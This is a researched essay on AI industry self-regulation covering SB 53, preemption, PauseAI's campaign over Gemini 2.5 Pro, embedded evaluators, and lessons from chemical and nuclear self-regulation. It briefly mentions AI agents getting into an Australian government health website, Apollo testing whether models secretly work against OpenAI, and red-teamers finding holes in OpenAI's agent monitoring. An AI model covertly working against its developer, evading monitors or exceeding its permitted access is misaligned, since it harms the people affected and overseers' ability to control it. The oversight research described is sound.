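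Edelman also stressed the role of professionals who carry ideas about compliance between companies and the law. People move between these roles in AI too. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group whose report laid the groundwork for SB 53, and he worked on the Carnegie report before he moved to Anthropic. Another of the Carnegie report's writers went to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers went to OpenAI. These moves aren't improper, and a state with few AI experts has to hire them from somewhere, but they mean that the people who decide what counts as compliance will often have learned it from one another.

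The two histories may still end differently. Congress began with an ambitious ban that employers gradually reduced to paperwork, whereas American AI laws began with the companies' paperwork, and some legislators have been trying to add substantive requirements. Illinois's audits are one step toward that, but an auditor who checks only whether a lab follows its own framework would have to approve a lab that follows a bad one.

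The Great American AI Act, a federal bill drafted by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft, which appeared in June 2026, would have the government license the auditors, who would also judge whether a company's safeguards against catastrophic risks were adequate and what it should change. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' judgments, but an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. Auditors could then impose rules that no lab had written. On Edelman's account, this is the difference that matters, because the auditors would judge results as well as procedures.

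SB 53 gave safety advocates some leverage, because a lab can no longer abandon its published safeguards without either explaining why or breaking the law. But if, in five years, no American law requires more than the labs' own frameworks, SB 53 will have entrenched the labs.

### The fight over SB 1047

California might have had a stricter law a year earlier. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

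OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, though all three had promised the White House that they would test their models for severe dangers. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set rules on such risks and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, replied that he was only asking large labs to do what they had already committed to do. Legislators can use pledges this way because a company that has promised to test its models cannot easily say that testing is impossible or absurd.

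Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if it was amended. Senator Scott Wiener accepted several of the company's changes, including dropping a proposed new agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom still vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how risky their use was.

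The veto delayed compulsory safety plans in California by a year, from January 2025 to January 2026, and the eventual requirements were weaker. SB 53 doesn't require an annual audit or ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. Ordinary lobbying explains what happened better than the companies' voluntary pledges do. Opponents of the vetoed bill mostly argued that it would harm innovation and that Congress should act instead, and Newsom criticised its design.

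In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI did something closer to forestalling a law. It asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both were voluntary, so a lab could have met its obligations in California by pointing to promises it had made elsewhere. The request is evidence that OpenAI tried to use voluntary action against a law, but the legislature did not include the exemption in SB 53.

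Some opponents of AI legislation have also spent money to fight it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The industry would need such a fund less if it could satisfy legislators with pledges.

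### Federal preemption as the price of a law

Each new state law can be stricter than the last, as the sequence from SB 53 to SB 315 suggests. Federal preemption, in which a national law bars states from legislating on the same matter, could stop this.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years without replacing it with federal rules. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the ban on behalf of hundreds of businesses, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

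Even before that vote, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* of the subtler danger that Congress might pass a weak law scripted by the industry. The law would require companies to disclose a few facts and stop states from requiring more. They counted Amodei's proposal for a federal transparency standard as part of the threat, because it could make a low standard look like a sensible compromise.

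The regulation of facial recognition set a precedent. In 2019 many campaigners wanted to ban the police from using the technology, and several technology companies began to say they supported regulation. Washington state then passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that provided for optional audits and consultation and let the police keep using facial recognition.

The federal bills of 2026 offered more than that in return for preemption, but the proposed preemption also expanded. The draft of the Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, while still letting them regulate how people use the models. By the end of July, Trahan and Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act federal law and override the states permanently.

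In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi gave a first assessment of the FRONTIER Act before reading all of it. He noted that it would create an emergency shutdown power, but he did not yet judge whether the bill was worthwhile. He worried that a single official at the Commerce Department would enforce the law, because nobody could step in if that official chose not to. The bill also did not require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level.

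Even a three-year freeze would have blocked SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 if Congress had imposed it in July 2023, when the first companies made their White House commitments. Under a permanent freeze, a law based on what labs did in 2025 could remain the limit of what they have to do in 2035, unless Congress improved it.

Anton Leicht, a policy writer whom Transformer cites, still thinks the trade in the Great American AI Act is worthwhile. He argues that the federal government would start to build the staff and expertise it needs, and that waiting for a better Congress would waste time. This is a reasonable argument for accepting three years of preemption in exchange for auditors with real power, but a poor one for accepting permanent preemption in exchange for transparency that California already requires.

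A federal safety law also does not need preemption to work. The AI Kill Switch Act, a 15-page bill that appeared around the same time as the FRONTIER Act, would require large companies to be able to shut down their models and would not preempt state laws. Supporters include preemption in the larger bills to win votes and to spare companies from following many different rules. Those reasons are political and commercial, and safety advocates can bargain over them.

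### Calls for mandatory rules in late 2026

By the middle of 2026, some labs were asking for more than the states had passed. Anthropic had backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but in June Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he now considered transparency insufficient and wanted mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that he was open to mandatory testing before release, but that the "right version matters a lot".

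Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. The Turkish broadcaster NTV, in *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı* (2026), summarises the five things he wants in a law:

- risk assessments that also cover training and use inside the company, and public reports of serious incidents
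- compulsory testing and audits by the government or licensed independent organisations
- independent evaluators inside each lab with the same access as employees
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to make its successors more capable
- a power for the authorities to stop the training or use of a highly capable model that does not meet safety standards

Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also wanted a federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed, and said that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm the company carelessly caused. These positions address much of what Brennan and her colleagues had feared from him in 2025.

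The waiting period is the best evidence that he is asking for more than making Anthropic's current practice the standard for every lab. Anthropic has begun a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The law he proposes would make every lab wait at least four times as long.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said the delay was for work on security and alignment and was not caused by a security breach. This delay was closer to stopping on a warning alone than the August and September pauses were, although it came only a few months after the break-ins.

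Grande (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for tighter rules on 30 November and cited their own recent pauses in support. A lab that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, so it has a selfish reason to want a law that slows everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests a different selfish reason, that such rules would protect large labs from newcomers. Either motive could lead a company to support a stricter law. The simple model of forestalling leaves out this possibility because it assumes that every law hurts the company.

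The proposals could still turn into paperwork. Zvi supports most of them but suspects xAI or Meta could game a mandatory risk report without much difficulty. He also says labs have not given their embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. If even the labs that volunteered are withholding access, a law would have to specify what evaluators may see.

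Australia's government has gone further towards compulsory rules without waiting for the labs to agree on them. On 10 November it said it would legislate for all frontier AI companies operating in the country, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and keep up with new standards. A new regulator could impose significant penalties.

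Most of these duties resemble pledges that companies had made in Seoul or at the White House. Those pledges may have helped establish what a law should contain, but they did not create the political will to legislate. On the same day, the government published the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website. It called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. A parliamentary committee had already recommended all six duties in October. The plan does not yet have a draft law, a start date or a definition of a frontier company, and companies will have many chances to influence those details.

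In the United States, Republicans in Congress have done little, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that they could pass a bill, though the White House may resist it. Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, so he cannot count on much help from elsewhere. Terry also notes that Amodei is asking the government to adopt his own proposals. Anthropic's support would be more revealing if it continued after Congress rewrote them, for example by giving a regulator unrestricted access to Anthropic's models or a longer waiting period.

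## How safety advocates have used these bodies and pledges

Safety advocates can press a lab directly without waiting for a law. The fourth test is whether industry bodies and pledges help them do so. Advocates have four main ways to apply this pressure, and a company can avoid each one.

| Route | What the advocate needs | How the company can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the company to its public word | A promise specific enough to break, proof that the company broke it, and an audience the company cares about | Dispute what the words cover, comply late or rewrite the promise |
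| Strengthen staff who already want the safeguard | A written rule that staff can cite, and protection for those who cite it | Overrule them, keep information from them or dismiss them |
| Gain access for outside evaluators | Access before the company decides, and the right to publish | Pick the evaluators, narrow their questions or black out their findings |
| Fund independent research | Money that the labs do not control, and something to study without their permission | Ignore the results, withhold access or hire the researchers |

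### The campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it said was ahead of its rivals, without publishing any safety results. Nine days later Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said the release was "experimental". She said Google had tested the model and would publish a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests, when the full version came out. But Google had already offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users.

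Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports. The pledge covered only frontier models, but Google could hardly claim that the model was not one while advertising it as ahead of its rivals. Google published a short model card on 16 April and a 17-page supplement on 28 April. The supplement said that outsiders had tested the model but did not name them.

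PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a moratorium on frontier AI development, based its case on the Seoul commitments instead. In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing their models' risks. A company that involved no outsiders could keep this promise by saying so. Google had declined to tell Fortune whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* therefore accuses Google of explicitly violating paragraph VIII, but only of breaking the spirit of its promise to assess risks before release. The distinction is fair, since Google said it had done the tests.

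PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter published on 29 August, lists 63 parliamentarians as signatories, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. Fewer than a quarter of the signatories were members of the House of Commons, which would have to pass any British AI law. Of the rest, 27 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and the others in the House of Lords. PauseAI's volunteers had found signatories by emailing their own representatives, which takes very little time or money.

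The letter asked Google to do three things:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they did so

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the AI Security Institute and others had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). It also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested it. But it admitted that the institute had received the model only after its release. This was worse than anything in the letter, because testing after release cannot affect whether the company releases the model.

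Google did better with its next major release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November, the same month as the model. Zvi's newsletter carried a complaint that Google had again not named its outside testers, but Google DeepMind (2025) publicly named the same three organisations in December. The AI Security Institute has also announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared access to data.

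The campaign may have contributed to these changes, but Google has not credited it, and the code of practice the EU published in July 2025 gave Google another reason to report on time. Google also does not seem to have published the timetable that the letter asked for. The best evidence of the campaign's influence is that in August Google answered a question it had avoided in April. That is leverage over what Google disclosed, which matters less than leverage over when it released the model.

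Other companies faced less pressure. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI had still published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London, which suggests that holding companies to their pledges depends partly on where volunteers live.

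Miller concluded that voluntary commitments were not working and that Britain needed "real regulation". PauseAI could therefore use the Seoul commitments even if Google ignored the letter, because it could cite a broken commitment as a reason to pass a law.

### Why defensive measures can help critics later

Even a measure that looks purely defensive, such as a thin model card published three weeks late, can later help a company's critics. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) examines 300 large American firms, chosen at random from those in the Fortune 500 at some point between 1993 and 2009. It covers two devices for managing criticism, an annual report on social responsibility and a board committee to oversee that work. Firms that faced more boycotts and shareholder proposals were more likely to adopt these devices.

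The three sociologists then asked whether the devices made firms more receptive to later demands. They measured this by how firms responded when shareholders proposed a change on a social issue. A firm could agree, let all the shareholders vote, or ask the stock market regulator for permission to keep the proposal off the ballot. Such votes don't bind the company, and almost every proposal loses, but a company may still make the change afterward. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) gives the example of a 2011 proposal that McDonald's replace its foam cups. Shareholders voted it down, but within two years McDonald's was using paper cups in its American stores.

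A firm's score ran from −1, if it fought every proposal, to 1, if it agreed to them all. If a firm agreed to P proposals and fought N out of a total of V, its score was:

- (P² − PN) / V² if it agreed to more than it fought
- (PN − N²) / V² if it fought more than it agreed to
- 0 if the two numbers were equal

A firm that agreed to three of five proposals, fought one and put one to a vote would score (9 − 3) / 25, or 0.24.

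McDonnell and her colleagues matched 121 cases in which a firm adopted a device with firms that were about as likely to adopt it that year but didn't. After a year, the adopters' scores had risen by 0.23 relative to the others, roughly the difference between the imaginary firm above and one that fights as many proposals as it accepts. The difference was still 0.21 after four years.

The study's figures also imply that most of the one-year difference arose because firms without a device became less receptive. Their scores fell by about 0.15, while adopters' scores rose by about 0.09. The devices may have done more to prevent a decline in receptiveness than to increase it.

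The firms seem to have adopted the devices to defend themselves, but the devices still made them more open to critics, which is evidence against the view that defensive bodies only protect incumbents. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that a report gives critics information and makes somebody inside the firm collect it, while directors on a committee can be blamed for what they overlook. They also checked whether firms had issued the reports simply as concessions to shareholders who had asked for one, and found only three such cases.

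However, outside ratings of the firms' social responsibility did not rise as the firms became more receptive. The researchers take this as evidence that the devices, rather than a general improvement in conduct, caused the increase in receptivity. But the firms may have learned to negotiate without learning to behave better. Because the study concerns devices inside single firms, it is more relevant to the board committees in the White House Accord than to the Frontier Model Forum, where outsiders cannot put anything to a vote.

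Receptive firms may also attract more pressure from activists. McDonnell, Soule and King argue in *Taking Aim* (2017) that activists most often target the most receptive and the most resistant firms, and leave neutral ones alone. A lab that grants evaluators access should therefore expect requests for more, and its leaders might come to think that competitors that never granted any are better off.

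### Employees inside and outside the room

An employee who wants to delay a release has a stronger case if she can cite a published safety framework as well as her own judgement. She may also need to talk to people outside the company without losing her job. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

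OpenAI disputes this. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three had been closely involved in an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, into the Hugging Face attack. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could discourage others. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to evaluators.

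Employees can also apply pressure together, which makes it harder to single out any one of them. They did so in July 2026 with a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that bypassed the industry bodies. Bypassing the Forum made sense because its directors are appointed by the companies whose pace the employees wanted to discuss.

Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had almost the same title as the letter. The letter may have influenced him, but so may the attack on Hugging Face or the researchers who, CNBC reports, had left Anthropic and warned publicly about existential threats. If the letter helped, the employees gained that leverage by speaking publicly, not through the Forum.

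### Evaluators with a desk at the lab

Outside evaluators used to see little more of a model than a customer would. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (November 2025) recorded that evaluators accessed Anthropic's models through an API, an interface for sending a model requests and reading its answers. Evaluators might find this way that a model lies, but they could not see which part of its training had encouraged the lying or whether the lab's staff already knew about it.

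The employee-level access that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 was meant to close that gap, but the agreements that followed differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Material for an agreed investigation, such as one large training run |
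| What they cannot see | Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture | Staff messages on Slack, among other things |
| What they may publish | Their findings, with narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly | Varies; OpenAI can request redactions, but Apollo says not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Six METR employees have office space and equipment at Anthropic, and the company cannot veto their findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, and that the categories of information it may redact are fixed in advance.

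METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, the group behind the virology test that the AI Safety Fund supported, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An "embedded evaluator" could therefore be free to contradict Anthropic in public or need its permission first.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

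OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which Zvi considers good choices. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models might secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had proposed a broad survey, but its study covers only misbehaviour in a single training run.

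Apollo's terms limit what it can publish about what OpenAI staff tell it. Suppose an OpenAI engineer says that her team switched off a safety monitor to finish a training run on time. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm information and how this limits the conclusions, but not that the team switched off a monitor.

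None of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Balesni and the two other dismissed researchers see the arrangement as a retreat from what Altman promised. OpenAI says it fulfils the White House Accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator. That may be true, and it suggests that a company can also get out of a strong pledge by later signing a weaker one and measuring itself against that.

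Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results hold outside the test settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A favourable report from an embedded evaluator, even one with generous access, might therefore reassure people more than it should.

In October, METR reported that two outside evaluators, one from METR and one from Redwood, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its publications. This gives OpenAI specific problems to fix, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have announced that it delayed or withheld a model because of an embedded evaluator's findings. Such an announcement would be much stronger evidence of leverage.

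### Paying for research the labs do not control

METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, almost six times the size of the Forum's AI Safety Fund and more than 20 times the Forum's revenue in fiscal 2025. A well-known evaluator therefore doesn't need a lab's money to survive.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but labs including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. A donor could pay for the use but could not replace access to an unreleased model or the records of a training run. Independent funding is therefore most useful for research on models that anyone can use, such as building a public test of dangerous knowledge, and less useful for finding out what a lab does before release.

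A lab can also try to buy the researchers. Zvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it stayed independent. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns at OpenAI, but its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

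### The case that the labs have absorbed their critics

The co-optation argument does not assume that anyone acts in bad faith. The lab decides whom to invite, so an evaluator who wants to see its next model has a reason to phrase her criticism of the current one gently. If she works for a small organisation, losing one lab could mean losing most of her work. Her best-paid next job is probably at a lab too. Once inside, she signs confidentiality agreements, so she can say less than a journalist could, even though she knows more. Colleagues who stay outside can speak freely, but the lab can dismiss them as uninformed.

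Outside evaluators also give the labs a reply to their critics. Reuters reports that AI companies present them as a guardrail that lets the companies develop the technology safely without slowing down. An evaluator who joined because she wanted slower development could therefore help the labs argue against it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether she had changed what the lab did, or whether the lab had influenced her to soften a report that appeared favourable.

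METR's record is the best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a lab without losing access. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on whether AI could automate AI research and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported. METR criticised Anthropic's survey of its own staff for its small sample and its framing, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI was already speeding up research substantially. Anthropic still had METR review two sections of its next risk report, and in October it gave METR's staff the deepest access of any evaluator.

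This one case doesn't show that every evaluator can safely criticise a lab harshly. METR is well funded and widely known, so dropping it would have looked bad, but a little-known evaluator lacks that protection. METR also criticised an argument in a report, which is less damaging to a lab than a finding that it should withhold a profitable model.

Co-optation can also give outsiders influence over the organization that brings them in. The sociologist Philip Selznick described this in his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public agency. Powerful local interests that the agency brought into its work then shaped its policy. McDonnell and colleagues compare their result to Selznick's because the firms that adopted defensive devices gradually let activists in. But they did not study whether the activists became more moderate in return.

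PauseAI hardly fits the argument. It asked Google only to keep its existing promises, but it still called for a moratorium, and its British director wanted regulation instead of pledges. It also had no access to lose, so it was free to accuse Google of a breach of trust. But without access, it had to learn from a magazine that the AI Security Institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

The evaluators' negotiations with Anthropic suggest that labs and evaluators depend on each other. Earlier in the week of METR's agreement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish. A person familiar with the talks then said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic had promised the public that it would use evaluators, so it needed one that the public would believe, and METR could have embarrassed it by refusing. That threat works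 only while credible evaluators are scarce and insist on similar terms. If a lab can satisfy its pledge by hiring a business partner such as Accenture, it has less reason to accept the terms METR would demand.

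## What self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power, finance and forestry shows

METR can examine Anthropic's models only because Anthropic agreed, and the Frontier Model Forum has announced no penalty for members that ignore its guidance. Four older industries have tried other arrangements long enough to have a track record. American chemical companies assessed themselves, while nuclear operators inspect each other and tell a regulator about the worst cases. Stockbrokers must join a body that can fine or expel them. In forestry, environmental groups helped found a certification body and share control of it with companies.

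### Chemicals: codes without inspectors

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required every member to take part.

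Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not limit how much pollution they could release. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but a programme to save office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association, whose approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had a policy of expelling companies that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

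Such a programme might still work, because executives of lagging companies have to face their peers at meetings, and companies can learn from each other how to cut pollution more cheaply. It might also attract companies that want a respectable label but make little effort once they have it. King and Lenox tested these possibilities with a federal database of the toxic chemical releases that factories must report. They followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

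The two researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on the amount a factory can spill before it has to report an emergency. That amount is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so they counted a pound of the most toxic chemicals as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size normally released in each branch of the industry, and scored every factory by how far it was above or below that level. A firm's score was the average for its factories, weighted by their size.

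The firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in their part of the industry. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than firms outside the programme. The industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the whole period, but members cut theirs no faster than they had before the programme, while other firms sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by drawing public attention to the companies that had not joined.

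The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference between members and others was no longer statistically significant. But that method can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

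In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 3,278 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001. They tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join. A simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was if the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, and better than it was if they already planned to cut pollution.

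They used a factor that affects whether a firm joins but does not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose local politicians force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has already done some of the work, so all its plants are more likely to join the programme. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana changes after Dow joins for this reason, the programme is a plausible cause. The method would fail if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant too, so the researchers used statistical tests to check for this.

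Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing three to four years of progress. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because an earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found an increase only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the published study found that members did better on average.

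Other voluntary programmes have a better record, and some researchers find such programmes quite effective, though this is much debated (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). But the favourable studies cited in that paper examined a programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which could threaten to regulate the companies that took part.

The chemical industry eventually added outside checks. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). From 2005 every member needed independent certification (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). King later wrote that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with helping the industry's programme achieve its promise (*The Promise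 and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Tuck School of Business).

The pollution estimates end in 2001, so they cannot show whether certification worked. Without certification, Responsible Care members did not outperform companies that had promised nothing, even though the program had detailed codes, regular meetings and signatures from chief executives. AI safety frameworks resemble those early codes in that they mostly describe procedures and let each lab decide what result is good enough.

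### Nuclear power: inspectors, insurers and a regulator

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards as well as obey stricter government ones. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

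Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes INPO as a surprising success. The title refers to the companies' position after Three Mile Island, when another meltdown at the worst-run plant could have ended nuclear power for all of them. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling drew on the book when it considered whether oil companies should have a similar body.

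INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks at the site and one or two more on the report. About a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were experts on loan from the industry, who could not come from the company under inspection. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and management. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want companies to do only what was on the list.

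INPO was expensive to run, with about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010. That was about $3.8 million for each of the 26 companies it inspected, while the Frontier Model Forum collected about $500,000 per member in fiscal 2025. INPO also matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting.

INPO graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 meant problems serious enough to require a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Later, at a larger dinner, INPO praised the plants that got a 1. The chief executives might also lend staff to a struggling plant, because its problems could become theirs.

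Besides avoiding embarrassment, plants with good grades paid less for insurance against damage and interruptions, which the plants bought from a company they owned together. No company ever left INPO. One that did would have had to convince the insurer that it had an equally good replacement, and the insurer's board would soon have discussed cancelling the company's cover.

INPO showed its power at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious safety problems, including workers who slept on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the company's response and sent more inspectors and letters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down, and a panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

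This case fits the claim that governance bodies protect incumbents, but in a way the claim's critics may accept. INPO's board, made up of industry executives, protected the industry by punishing one of its members. An industry-run body can therefore constrain a powerful company when other companies fear that its failure will ruin them.

INPO had no legal authority, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office. Only the NRC could issue regulations, fine a company or order a shutdown. Its inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's evaluations and check that the company had told the NRC about any significant danger. King and Lenox quote Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Peach Bottom's managers had ignored INPO for years, which suggests that peer pressure might have failed if nobody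 had been able to close the plant.

INPO's work also replaced some of the government's. In 1982 the NRC cut a set of special inspections from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar ones. The GAO found no evidence that by 1991 the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already sent the companies a confidential one, so the public might not have known about those problems. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless.

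INPO's officials argued that publishing their evaluations would make companies defensive and less candid. A company worried about bad publicity might aim only to meet the legal minimum. The argument is plausible, since a plant manager is more likely to admit a mistake to a fellow engineer than to a newspaper. But secrecy also leaves safety advocates with very little they can use. INPO's board has an outside council of 9 to 15 professionals, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, but they come from fields such as education, engineering and finance, and they only give advice.

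It is hard to know how much safer INPO made the plants. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer after the 1980s, and workers' exposure to radiation fell. But every operator joined INPO, so there were no comparable plants outside it. The NRC was also tightening its rules, and operators were gaining experience.

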